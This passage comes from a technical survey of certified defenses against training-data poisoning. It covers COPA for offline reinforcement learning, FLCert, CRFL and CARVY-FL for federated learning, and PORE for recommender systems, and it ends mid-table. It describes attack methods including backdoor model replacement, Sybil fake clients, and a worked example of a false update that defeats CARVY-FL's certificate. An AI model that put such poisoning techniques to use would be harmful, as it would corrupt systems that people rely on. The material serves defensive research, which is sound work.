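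Finding the smallest correct set for TPARL is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every element of a list. Each rival action corresponds to an element, and each subpolicy corresponds to the set of actions it voted for within the window. To make its preferred action win, the attacker needs a few subpolicies that together take at least one vote from every rival. PARL avoids this difficulty because each subpolicy casts only one vote, so counting is enough.

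Wu and colleagues read the result as a sign of TPARL's robustness, since an attacker who only wants to change the action can find the best attack efficiently, but one who wants a particular action faces the NP-complete problem. This protection is weak in practice because the proof relies on problems in which the number of actions and the length of the window keep growing. It does not show that the calculation is hard with Freeway's three actions and a window of four states. For DPARL, it is unknown whether the exact set can be computed efficiently.

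### COPA's reward experiments

Wu and colleagues could certify only short runs in the two Atari games because the tree grew too large for longer ones. The table gives the number of steps they covered and the total reward at attack size 0, for PARL with 50 parts and DQN. The usual run lengths for the Atari games come from Liu and colleagues.

| Environment | Steps covered by the bound | Usual length of a run | Total reward at attack size 0 |
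|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 400 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Breakout | 75 | 600 | 2 |
| Highway | 30 | 30 | 28.31 |

Only the Highway bound covers a complete run. In Breakout, the same policy averaged 60.25 points in runs of up to 1,000 steps, so the certificate covers only the first two points of a much longer game.

As the attack grew, the bounds followed much the same pattern as the action certificates. Policies in Freeway tolerated larger attacks than those in Breakout or Highway. Pooling votes over time raised the bounds in Freeway but not in the other two, and 50 parts gave higher bounds than 30. QR-DQN and C51 almost always beat DQN. Changing the run length altered the ranking of the policies only slightly. DPARL sometimes had lower bounds than TPARL. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because an attacker can manipulate the choice of window, or because DPARL's possible action sets are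 too large. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues report that COPA still guarantees at least half the reward when 0.008% of trajectories are poisoned in Freeway and 0.0075% in Breakout. In the logs that Wu and colleagues used, those shares come to about 10 trajectories for Freeway and 16 for Breakout. Breakout's larger count is odd, because Freeway tolerated larger attacks. But the measure is crude for such short runs, since half of Breakout's total is a single point.

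### Bounding reward with noise

Liu and colleagues avoid the tree altogether by deriving their reward bound, like their action certificates, from differential privacy. For any log D, any log $\tilde D$ within r corruptions of it, and any set S of possible trained policies, the training procedure M satisfies

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D) \in S] + \delta.$$

A small ε means the two logs lead to nearly the same distribution of policies, and δ allows for a small additional difference. ε grows with the number of corruptions and shrinks as noise is added. The defender caps the influence of each sampled item on a training update and scales the noise to that cap, so the noise can hide any one item's contribution.

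The reward bound follows in a few lines. Suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and b, and let J be its average over the randomness of both training and the environment. For any threshold, the probability that a policy earns more than that threshold obeys the inequality above. Adding up these probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to b gives the average reward, so $J(\pi) \le e^{\varepsilon} J(\tilde\pi) + b\delta$, where π is the policy from the clean log and $\tilde\pi$ the one from the poisoned log. Rearranged, this is

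$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,\bigl(J(\pi) - b\delta\bigr).$$

If the policy averages 80 points out of a possible 100, and r corruptions correspond to ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the poisoned policy must average at least 48.5. At ε = 1, the bound falls to 29.4. When rewards can be negative, gains may shrink by a factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and losses may grow by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which weakens the bound considerably.

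This argument does not involve actions, so they can be continuous, such as the force a robot applies at each joint. The environment can also be random, because the average already accounts for chance. Liu and colleagues mostly use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the combined effect of many noisy updates more tightly. With DQN in Freeway at a noise level of 2, the average certified size for actions was 58.7 trajectories with this variant and would have been 0.7 with the definition above.

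The defender still has to estimate the average reward from test runs. Liu and colleagues played ten runs with each of their 50 policies. With 500 runs and an error probability of 0.001, the statistical inequality they use leaves an uncertainty of 0.087 in the estimated distribution of rewards, which can lower the certified average reward by as much as 8.7% of the maximum reward. The inequality requires independent runs, but ten runs by the same policy all depend on how that policy's training turned out. If the 50 policies differ much from one another, the true uncertainty is larger.

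### Corrupted transitions and corrupted trajectories

Liu and colleagues certify against two kinds of tampering. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the records of single steps in a finished log, and each edited record counts as one corruption. In trajectory-level poisoning, the only kind COPA covers, the attacker interferes during a run, and the whole trajectory counts as one corruption.

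Transition-level and trajectory-level certificates need different forms of training. For transitions, the defender samples individual records and caps their effect on the update. For trajectories, the defender uses a procedure from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. The defender trains a copy of the current model on one trajectory at a time, caps the total change that each trajectory produces, then averages the changes and adds noise. No single training run yet provides both certificates.

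For the same reward bound, the certificates tolerated about ten times as many corrupted transitions as corrupted trajectories. Each trajectory held about 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory certificate covered roughly a hundred times as many altered transitions as the transition certificate. An attacker who can pick individual transitions does more damage with each one.

### The price of noise

Liu and colleagues tested continuous actions on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using the implicit Q-learning algorithm and a log of 2,000 trajectories. The table shows how the average reward without an attack fell as they added noise. A dash marks a noise level they did not report for that task.

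| Task and algorithm | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 | Noise 2.0 | Noise 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, implicit Q-learning | 96.47 | 90.5 | – | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | – | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | – | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 | – |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 | – |

In Half Cheetah, reward fell by 14% at the highest level. In Freeway, most of the loss came when noise was first added. Between noise 1 and noise 3, DQN lost less than one more point, while the average certified size of its actions rose from 32.6 trajectories to 102.4. In Breakout, C51 lost almost three quarters of its score at noise 2, and a certificate for a policy that plays so badly is of little use.

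For Half Cheetah at noise 2, the certified bound on the average reward was 48.76 with 10% of the trajectories poisoned and 23.17 with 20%. These are 56% and 27% of the average reward from the same training on clean data. Liu and colleagues also ran two attacks, 150 times each. One replaced the rewards in the poisoned trajectories with random values between −1 and 1, and the other reversed their signs.

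| Attack | Poisoned trajectories | Average reward | Lowest reward in any run | Certified bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 200 (10%) | 79.73 | 76.52 | 48.76 |
| Random rewards | 400 (20%) | 75.94 | 71.96 | 23.17 |
| Reversed rewards | 200 (10%) | 68.49 | 61.33 | 48.76 |
| Reversed rewards | 400 (20%) | 60.97 | 56.39 | 23.17 |

Even the lowest runs stayed well above the bounds. The bounds may be loose, but the gap may also reflect weak attacks, since both were simple and neither was designed to defeat this defense. Stronger attacks exist against ordinary training. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rare patterns of behavior that span several steps and poisoned those. They report that poisoning 1% of a dataset can lower performance by 90%. In COPA's Freeway log,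 1% would be about 1,200 trajectories, far more than the 25 that could be certified with 50 parts.

### Comparing the two methods

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the reward in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. The ratio is about 900, but most of it comes from the difference in log size. Their Freeway log had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. COPA's percentage cannot refer to that log, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. It fits the original log of 121,892 trajectories, where it amounts to about ten. Counted in trajectories, the advantage is therefore about sevenfold, or fourteenfold for altered trajectories, because COPA counts each of those twice. In Breakout, their method tolerates 75 poisoned trajectories (2.05% of 3,648), against 16 for COPA.

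Comparing corruptions as percentages of the log puts COPA at a disadvantage on long logs, because its cap of 25 corruptions does not grow with the log. A longer log should help the differential privacy method, since each training batch then includes any given trajectory less often. The two methods also bound different rewards. COPA's figure is for a total reward of about four points in the first 400 steps of Freeway, while the differential privacy bound covers the whole game.

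Unlike the newer noise-based method, however, COPA bounds the actual total reward of a particular run by the policy in use, and its bound holds with certainty. The noise-based bound applies to an average over all the policies that training might have produced and all the runs they might have. An average of at least 48 points is compatible with half of the runs earning 96 and the other half earning nothing. Runs that earn nothing hardly matter in a video game, but an operator of self-driving cars would want to know about them. But COPA's guarantee covers only one start and one fixed sequence of events, so it doesn't apply to the other drives the car will make.

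*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses the problem with averages by certifying the expected utility of the total reward, which can give bad runs extra weight. Making the policy more risk-averse in training raised the certified bound at first, but eventually lowered it because the policy became too cautious. The attacker alters what a trained policy observes, not its training data, so the result does not transfer directly to poisoned logs.

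### Suspect logs, triggers and small edits

Both reward bounds start from a clean log and limit how much an attack could reduce the reward. A defender may instead suspect that the log is already poisoned. For classifiers, the vote-margin certificate works equally well in that case, because it guarantees the same label whether the poison is added or removed. For reward, a lower bound computed from a poisoned log gives the least that a policy trained on the clean log would have earned, but the defender needs to know the most it could have earned to judge how much the attack has reduced the reward. In COPA-Search, the best completed branch would give this maximum if the search did not discard branches with high totals. The differential-privacy argument gives an upper bound directly, $J(\pi) \le e^{\varepsilon} J(\tilde\pi) + b\delta$.

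Backdoors are harder to certify against because both methods certify the reward that a policy earns in an unmodified environment. If the attacker can also place a trigger in the environment, such as a sticker on a road sign, the policy may reach states that neither the search tree nor the test runs contained. COPA's action certificates still apply in those states, because the defender can count the votes in any state the policy encounters.

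The certificates also cover only a limited number of changed items, regardless of how much each one changes. A slight edit to every trajectory therefore exceeds any certified size. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing attacks waste effort by applying rigid limits to each local change, and that current algorithms are fragile against better-planned attacks. Neither reward bound applies if such an attack changes more trajectories than the certified size.

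Some environments may be inherently hard to poison. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies when an attacker who changes only rewards can impose a chosen policy in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Earlier work showed that such attacks can be impossible on a limited budget when the environment has a small, finite set of states. Defenders could use such results to identify which tasks most need protection, though the results cover a narrower range of attacks than COPA does.

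A defender with some trusted data can also give suspicious trajectories less weight. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does this using a classifier trained to distinguish a small vetted set of trajectories from the rest of the log. COPA could do the same inside each part without losing its guarantee, provided that each part's classifier learns only from that part and the vetted set. One corrupted trajectory would then still affect only one subpolicy.

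## Federated learning: voting among groups of clients

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with the people or organizations that hold it. The participants, called clients, may be phones, sensors or hospitals. In each round, a central server sends the current global model to the clients. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own data and returns the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server then combines the updates into the next global model, usually with FedAvg, which averages them weighted by the amount of data each client has. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard.

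The server never sees the training data, so it cannot sort examples into parts as Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) does. A certificate that counts corrupted examples would also not help much, because an attacker who controls a client controls everything on it. If the 60,000 MNIST training images are spread evenly over 1,000 clients, each client holds 60. DPA's median certified size with 1,200 parts was 448 insertions or deletions, which would cover seven clients that each add 60 images, or three that each alter all 60 of their images.

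A malicious client can also ignore its data and send any numbers as its update. In an attack called model replacement, the client trains a model with a backdoor and scales up its update to outweigh the others. With ten equally weighted clients, it multiplies the update by ten. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the average is close to the attacker's model.

Many defenses replace the average with a rule that resists outliers. For example, Krum selects the update closest to its neighbors, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. These rules can limit how far an attacker moves the parameters, but a small move may still change a label. Attackers also keep finding ways around them. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) got past eight defenses using compromised devices that never communicated.

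### The 2021 ensemble

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) treats the whole client as the unit of corruption. Its method is bagging with clients in place of examples. The server draws many random groups of clients, runs ordinary federated learning separately within each group, and combines the predictions of the resulting global models by vote. A malicious client can affect only the models of the groups it belongs to, whether it tampers with its data, its updates or both.

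Suppose r of the n clients are malicious and each group contains s different clients. The share of possible groups without any malicious client is $\binom{n-r}{s}/\binom{n}{s}$. In the worst case, every other group switches its vote from the winning label A to the runner-up B. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of all possible groups whose models vote for A and B, A still wins as long as

$$p_A - p_B > 2\left[1 - \binom{n-r}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right].$$

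With 1,000 clients, there are far too many possible groups of ten to train a model on each, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models and used a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $p_A$, as in bagging. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. It reached zero there because of the allowance for sampling error. They spread a total error probability of 0.001 over 10,000 test images, so even a unanimous vote of 500 models establishes only that $p_A$ is at least 0.968. With that value, the inequality certifies against at most 60 malicious clients.

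A small federation can avoid the sampling error by training a model on every possible group of clients. Cao and colleagues did this with HAR, a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, labeled with activities such as walking and sitting. They treated each person as a client and trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs, which gave a deterministic certificate. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients, when only 210 pairs are free of them and an attacker can outvote those pairs with the other 225.

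### FLCert's two ways of forming groups

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the random groups in a variant called FLCert-P (for probabilistic) and added FLCert-D (for deterministic), which uses disjoint groups. In FLCert-D, the server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID. A malicious client can change only its own group's vote, so the certified size is calculated as in DPA.

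A client keeps its user ID after registration, so an attacker who takes over an existing client cannot move it to another group. Taking over a client therefore counts as one corruption, whereas altering an example in DPA counts as two. A fake client that joins also affects only one group, so FLCert-D's guarantee covers fake clients too. FLCert-P's theorem compares federations of the same size, so it covers existing clients that turn malicious but not additional ones that join.

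As in DPA, training must be deterministic, so the server fixes the random seed. Because real phones go offline unpredictably, the guarantee must also assume that honest clients would have dropped out at the same times without the attack.

### 100 malicious clients out of 1,000

FLCert-D with 500 groups and FLCert-P with groups of two require the same amount of training, which makes them easy to compare. In FLCert-D, 100 malicious clients can affect at most 100 of the 500 groups, or 20%. If all 100 groups switch their votes from A to B, A's lead shrinks by 200 votes, so A needs a lead of 40% of all votes.

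In FLCert-P, the share of possible pairs with at least one malicious client is

$$1 - \frac{900 \times 899}{1000 \times 999} = 0.190,$$

so A needs a lead of just over 0.38. The requirement is slightly lower because about 1% of pairs contain two malicious clients, and the second one does no additional damage. FLCert-D's certificate has to allow for every malicious client landing in a different group.

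Estimation error more than cancels this advantage. FLCert-P must use a lower bound for $p_A$, and Cao and colleagues also assumed that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival. FLCert-D uses the actual count for the runner-up. The table shows the effect for 500 models and 10,000 test images, at the same total error probability of 0.001.

| | FLCert-D, 500 disjoint groups | FLCert-P, 500 random pairs |
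|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that 100 malicious clients can change | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Lead needed, before estimation error | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Votes needed if the rest all go to one rival | 350 | 398 |
| Certified size for a unanimous vote | 250 | 270 |

FLCert-P does better than FLCert-D only for attacks close to FLCert-D's limit of 250 clients. In the experiments on MNIST and on Reddit posts, FLCert-D also did better for small attacks and FLCert-P for large ones. Random pairs also leave a lot of data unused, since about 37% of the clients have not been in any group after 500 draws.

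FLCert-P cannot certify any prediction when the server trains too few models, because it abstains whenever the lower bound for $p_A$ is below one half. Cao and colleagues trained 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 15 on HAR. Even if all the models vote for the same label, the bound is only 0.447 on CIFAR-10 and 0.374 on HAR, so FLCert-P would abstain on every input, however accurate the models were. With 10,000 test images, the server needs at least 24 models for FLCert-P to give any answer, and with exactly 24 they must all agree.

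Training more models solves this but adds work for each client. With 500 random pairs of clients on HAR, certified accuracy stayed above zero with up to eight of the 30 clients malicious, but each client took part in about 33 models instead of one.

### Results on five datasets

The two versions of MNIST differ in how the images are distributed. In MNIST-0.1, every client has a similar mix of digits. In MNIST-0.5, half the images of each digit go to one tenth of the clients, so each client's images are mostly of one digit. The last column of the table gives half the number of groups, rounded down, which is the most that FLCert-D could certify.

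| Dataset | Task | Clients | Groups | Upper limit on certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | Digits, evenly distributed | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| MNIST-0.5 | Digits, unevenly distributed | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, unevenly distributed | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| HAR | Activity from phone sensors | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Reddit | Next word in a post | 80,000 | 500 | 250 |

FLCert-D reached a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST-0.1 and about 74% on MNIST-0.5 with 100 of the 1,000 clients malicious. The malicious clients hold a tenth of the training data and may do anything with it. The same number would have reduced the certified accuracy of the 2021 ensemble, which used groups of ten, to zero. FLCert-D's groups of two have fewer images to learn from, but each malicious client corrupts a much smaller share of the groups.

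Without an attack, a single model trained by FedAvg was more accurate than either version of FLCert on all five datasets. With one malicious client, the single model's certified accuracy is zero by worst-case reasoning, since one client can change a plain average to any value. Cao and colleagues also tested both methods against known attacks on MNIST-0.5, with 200 groups for FLCert. The single model generally did at least as well as FLCert when few clients were malicious, and FLCert did better when many were.

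Like COPA's action certificates, FLCert's certificates still apply when the input contains a backdoor trigger. Certified accuracy was about the same with and without triggers. A small trigger has little effect on models from groups without malicious clients, so those groups vote as they would on the ordinary image.

### What CRFL certifies

The 2022 comparison also gave zero for *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier certified defense, as soon as one client was malicious. CRFL protects against a narrower attack. It trains one global model. After each round but the last, the server scales the parameters down if they exceed a set size, then adds random noise. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each test input.

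The certificate guarantees the same label as training without the backdoor, provided that the attackers changed each poisoned example by no more than a certified distance d. The proof first bounds how far the attack can shift the distribution of noisy models, then calculates how large a shift the vote can absorb. When all attackers behave alike, the result simplifies to

$$d = \frac{\sigma}{R\,w\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,q\,L}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2C}}.$$

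Here σ is the amount of noise, R the number of attackers, w each attacker's weight in the average, and γ the factor by which attackers scale up their updates. τ is the number of local training steps, η the learning rate, and q the share of poisoned examples in each batch. L measures how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data. C is at most 1 and gets smaller if clean rounds after the attack weaken the backdoor.

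An attacker who doubles γ halves the certified distance, and the server cannot know γ. The proof also assumes that all attackers attack together in a single round and that the loss function is convex. Logistic regression, which Xie and colleagues used in their experiments, has a convex loss, but neural networks do not. The guarantee does not cover a client that rewrites its data completely or attacks in every round, which explains the zero.

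CRFL has the practical advantage of training one model instead of hundreds, and it can certify against a small change to many examples, which FLCert cannot do once the number of affected clients exceeds its certified size. However, the benefit of later clean rounds may not appear in practice. With the 2022 comparison's parameter size limit of 15 and noise level of 0.01, C is effectively 1, so clean rounds after the attack add nothing to the certified distance.

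Differential privacy, which Liu and colleagues later used to certify against corrupted trajectories, can also certify against a given number of malicious clients. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), the server limits the size of each user's update and adds noise.

### The cost of small groups

FLCert-D does not have to increase the work for clients. In a typical setup for MNIST-0.5, training a single global model takes 1,000 rounds and the server selects a tenth of the clients for each round, so each client trains in about 100 rounds. A small group's model has less data to fit and converges in fewer than 100 rounds, so its clients can take part in every round without doing more work. With equal work per client, FLCert-D certified 73% of test images against 100 malicious clients, compared with 74% after longer training.

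Most of the extra storage and computation is needed at prediction time, when someone has to store 500 models and run all of them on every input. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable because the models can run in parallel and compression can shrink them. That is plausible for a data center, but much less so for a phone keyboard that predicts each next word.

Small groups can also undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. If a group averages the updates of only two clients, either client can work out the other's update from its own and the change in the group's model. Researchers have shown that such updates can reveal training data.

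Hashing makes the groups uneven. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, the average is two clients per group, but about 135 groups are expected to have only one and about 68 to have none. Cao and colleagues describe the method without giving a rule for empty groups. Any fixed rule preserves the certificate, but the choice affects its strength. If empty groups abstain, about 432 votes remain and the largest possible certified size falls to roughly 216. If they use the untrained starting model, they all cast the same arbitrary vote, because every group in the experiments used the same random seed.

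Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, ran FLCert for comparison and avoided empty groups by placing one client in each group in advance and assigning the rest by hashing. The guarantee still holds against existing clients that turn malicious, as long as the server does not redo the placement when a client joins or leaves.

### Groups that vote on actions

The same grouping works when clients train a policy instead of a classifier. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, hash agents into groups, train one policy per group and let the policies vote on each action. For discrete actions, the certificate is identical to FLCert-D's.

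They also handle continuous actions, such as a steering force, which COPA's voting rules cannot. The combined action is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the actions that the K policies propose. If r agents are malicious and r is less than K/2, the combined action moves by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-r)}{K-2r},$$

where w is the largest distance between any policy's action and the median before the attack. With five groups, one malicious agent can move the action by up to 2.7w and two can move it by up to 6w. The bound is useful only when the policies nearly agree, so that w is small.

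The experiments tested much larger attacks than the theorems cover. By default, nine of 30 agents were malicious and there were five groups, so a certificate could cover at most two malicious agents, while nine are enough to reach every group. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the ensemble still kept the full reward of 500 under an attack that cut a single policy's reward to 101.4. In both cases the server combined updates with FedPG-BR, a robust rule designed for reinforcement learning. With FedAvg inside the groups, the ensemble remained vulnerable. Much of the ensemble's resistance therefore comes from the robust rule, and the vote-margin certificate cannot explain it.

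### When one attacker registers many clients

The value of a certificate that counts clients depends on how well the server can tell them apart. FLCert relies on user IDs that nobody can change after registration, but an attacker can still register many times and pose as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. Mouri and colleagues note that emulators make fake clients cheap to run, although client verification may detect them.

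The danger grows with the size of the federation because the certified size depends on the number of groups. With 80,000 Reddit users in 500 groups, no certificate can cover more than 250 clients, or 0.3% of the users. Hashing sends some fake accounts to the same group, so an attacker would need about 350 accounts to reach half the groups. Registering that many accounts is far easier than taking over 350 phones. A server could use more groups, but it would have to run more models for every prediction.

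Organizations with legal identities are easier to verify. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) accept updates only from hospitals with a digital credential from an authority such as a licensing board. They simulated ten hospitals that jointly train a model to predict which patients will die in the hospital. Three robust rules, including Krum and the coordinate-wise median, withstood a minority of fake hospitals but failed when half of the participants were fakes that had trained on real records with the labels reversed. The credential check kept performance at its attack-free level even when 60% of the participants were fake.

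This protection depends on an honest issuer and does not stop a real hospital from poisoning its own updates. In the experiments, one or two such hospitals damaged the averaged model, but the credential check combined with the median withstood them. Tertulino and colleagues did not test voting, which would complement credentials well by limiting what an attacker can do with the few clients that credentials let it obtain. With only ten hospitals, though, even a vote among five groups of two could certify predictions against at most two malicious hospitals.

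### CARVY-FL: mixing clients with different data

Hashing assigns clients to groups without regard to their data, which weakens the certificate when different clients hold different classes. Nakada and colleagues studied an extreme case with 100 clients in five types of 20. Clients of the first type had only the digits 0 and 1, the second type only 2 and 3, and so on. With 20 groups, the chance that hashing puts none of the 20 clients of a given type into a particular group is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. About seven of the 20 models will therefore have no training examples of a given digit and will almost certainly misclassify it. If the other 13 classify it correctly and the seven all predict the same wrong digit, the margin is 6 and the certified size is only 3.

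CARVY-FL, published in August 2026, tries to put one client of each type into every group. The server cannot see the clients' data, so each client trains the starting model for one pass over its own data and sends the server the update. Clients with different classes produce noticeably different updates. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and clusters the results with X-means, an algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters. It then shuffles each cluster and forms each group by taking one client from every cluster that still has clients, so the number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote as in FLCert.

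The next table gives the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy stayed above each level, for MNIST with 20 groups and 50 training images per client.

| Certified accuracy above | CARVY-FL | FLCert |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Without malicious clients, CARVY-FL and FLCert were almost equally accurate, at 90.2% and 89.7%, so nearly all of the gain comes from wider voting margins. When every group's training data includes every digit, the vote is often close to unanimous, and with 20 groups a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against up to ten malicious clients. CARVY-FL's certified accuracy also varied by only about one percentage point between runs, while FLCert's varied by about ten at four malicious clients. Nakada and colleagues also tried the opposite, grouping similar clients together, but accuracy fell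 to 26.7% even without an attack because each model was trained on only two digits.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert at similar certified accuracy. At two of the four data sizes, X-means identified the types incorrectly in one of ten runs and produced 25 groups instead of 20. Certified accuracy dropped in those runs but stayed above FLCert's.

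The researchers also ran a backdoor attack with model replacement. With eight malicious clients, the attack succeeded about 50% less often against CARVY-FL than against FLCert on MNIST, and about 40% less often on Fashion-MNIST. With 10 or 11 malicious clients, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse. The researchers put CARVY-FL's attackers in separate groups where possible, so 10 attackers controlled half the vote, whereas hashing put 10 attackers into 8.7 groups on average.

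### Can malicious clients corrupt the grouping?

The vote-margin proof requires that groups without a malicious client have the same members with and without the attack. Hashing ensures this because it assigns each client to a group using only that client's ID. In CARVY-FL, a client's group depends on everyone's updates, so a malicious client could change other clients' groups by sending a false update.

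Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may influence which group they join, but argue that certified accuracy already assumes the worst placement of malicious clients. This is true if the grouping is fixed. But a false update can also move honest clients between groups, and their calculation leaves out this effect because it uses a grouping formed without attackers.

The certificate can fail in a federation of six clients. Clients Z1, Z2 and Z3 have only images of zeros, and O1, O2 and O3 have only images of ones. CARVY-FL forms three pairs, each with one client of each kind. All three models classify an image of a zero correctly, so the vote is 3 to 0 and the certified size is 1. Suppose that Z1 is malicious and sends an update computed from ones in the grouping step. The server then finds two clients with zeros and four with ones, and divides them into four groups. The table shows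 one possible result for an image of a zero.

| Grouping without an attack | Vote | Grouping after Z1's false update | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1, O1 | zero | Z2, Z1 | one (Z1 controls the model) |
| Z2, O2 | zero | Z3, O1 | zero |
| Z3, O3 | zero | O2 | one (has never seen a zero) |
| | | O3 | one (has never seen a zero) |

The wrong label wins by 3 to 1, although the certificate ruled this out for one malicious client. The certificate fails because Z1 corrupts one vote directly and two more by leaving honest clients in groups without any zeros.

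In the setting with 100 clients, a single false update would probably do little harm. If a client of the first type poses as one of the second, the server forms 21 groups, and 19 of them still include an honest client of the first type. But the server also distributes the clusters differently, so almost every group may have new members, and none of the original votes is guaranteed to stay the same. Several attackers might also send updates designed to make X-means merge or split clusters. The runs in which X-means failed by accident are mildly reassuring, but they do not show what a deliberate attack could achieve.

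Two weaker guarantees still hold. If an attacker takes over clients only after the server has fixed the groups, their false updates can't affect the grouping, and the certificate holds in full. If malicious clients did influence the grouping, a certificate computed from the final votes still guarantees that the same groups would have given the same label if every client had trained honestly, but not that groups formed without the malicious clients' influence would have done so.

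A full repair would have to limit how many groups one false update can alter. The server could, for example, compare each update with fixed reference updates from a small trusted dataset, so that a client's type depends only on its own report. When a client leaves a type's list, the last client on that list could take its place. One false report would then alter at most three groups: the one the client left, the one its replacement came from and the one it joined. The server would therefore have to divide the certified size by three. Even a unanimous vote of 20 groups would then certify a prediction against only three malicious clients, a level at which FLCert already certified more than 60% of the MNIST test images.

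## Recommender systems: certifying part of a top-N list

A recommender system chooses which films, products or videos to show each user. Many such systems learn from a rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Most cells are empty because users rate only a small part of the catalog. An algorithm predicts the missing ratings, and the platform shows each user a top-N list, the N unrated items with the highest predictions.

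Most platforms let anyone open an account and rate items, so an attacker can poison the rating matrix by registering fake users. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims. Untargeted attacks make everyone's recommendations worse, which could benefit a rival platform. Targeted attacks promote or demote chosen items, which could benefit a seller. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes two simple methods. In a random attack, the fake users rate the target item and some randomly chosen ones. In a bandwagon attack, they rate the target and some popular items, which links the target to items many people like. More advanced attacks calculate the most damaging ratings for a particular algorithm. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) makes several of these attacks work better against other algorithms too, while adding about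 5% to the computing time.

Defenders usually try to detect and remove fake users, or to train models that tolerate them. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first certificate for recommender systems against fake users. The paper illustrates the problem with an example of four genuine users and five items. The last two columns of the table give each user's top recommendation before and after one fake user joins.

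| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – | – | item 5 | item 4 |
| User 2 | 4 | – | 5 | – | – | item 5 | item 5 |
| User 3 | – | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | item 1 | item 2 |
| User 4 | 4 | 2 | – | – | 4 | item 3 | item 3 |
| Fake user | – | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | | |

The fake user gives high ratings to items 2 and 4 and to item 3, which three of the four genuine users like. Users 1 and 3 then get items 4 and 2 as their top recommendations.

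### The certified intersection size

If an attack pushes one film out of a list of ten, the other nine are still useful, so PORE certifies only part of the list. The defender picks a set of items for each user, and PORE calculates the certified intersection size, r. At least r items from the set will be in the user's top-N list, no matter what ratings are submitted by up to e fake users.

The set can be the list that the user would get without an attack. At least r of those recommendations are then guaranteed to survive, although the guarantee does not identify which ones. The set can also be items that the user is known to like. The certified intersection size is then a lower bound on the quality of the list, similar to COPA's lower bound on a policy's reward.

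The corruption unit is a fake user, who may rate every item in the catalog. The attacker may also know all the genuine ratings and every detail of the algorithm. But the guarantee assumes genuine users' ratings stay the same, so it does not cover hijacked accounts.

### Why the samples overlap

PORE applies bagging to users by training each base recommender on the ratings of s randomly chosen users. Each base recommender then lists N′ items for every user in its sample, where N′ can be smaller than N. It lists nothing for other users, because many algorithms can recommend items only to users whose ratings they were trained on. For each user, PORE counts how many base recommenders listed each item and recommends the N items with the highest counts.

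Disjoint parts would not work with such algorithms. Each user would belong to one part and get a list from only one base recommender, so there would be no votes to combine, and a single fake user in the same part could control the result. With random samples, each user appears in many overlapping samples, so many base recommenders vote on that user's list.

The next table shows how voting protects the four users in the example. One of the four samples includes the fake user.

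| Users in the sample | List for user 1 | List for user 2 | List for user 3 | List for user 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | – | item 5 | – | item 3 |
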